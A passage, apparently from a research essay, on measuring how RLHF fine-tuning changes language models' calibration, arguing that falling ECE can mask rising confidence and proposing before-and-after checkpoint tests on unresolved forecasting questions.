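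The results also need to show the direction of the error. On the science questions, ordinary PPO lowered Llama's ECE from 9.3 to 6.8 points, which looks like better calibration, but the model's implied confidence rose. Reporting accuracy and mean confidence separately, along with the recalibration slope and intercept, would avoid this confusion.

Outsiders can't run such a test on the leading models without access to the intermediate checkpoints. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for recent releases from nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. The studies above use questions with known answers, so they don't test the claim that RLHF makes forecasts of world events too timid. Testing that claim would require the checkpoints from before and after RLHF to forecast the same unresolved events, with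 the outcomes coded in a fixed way.
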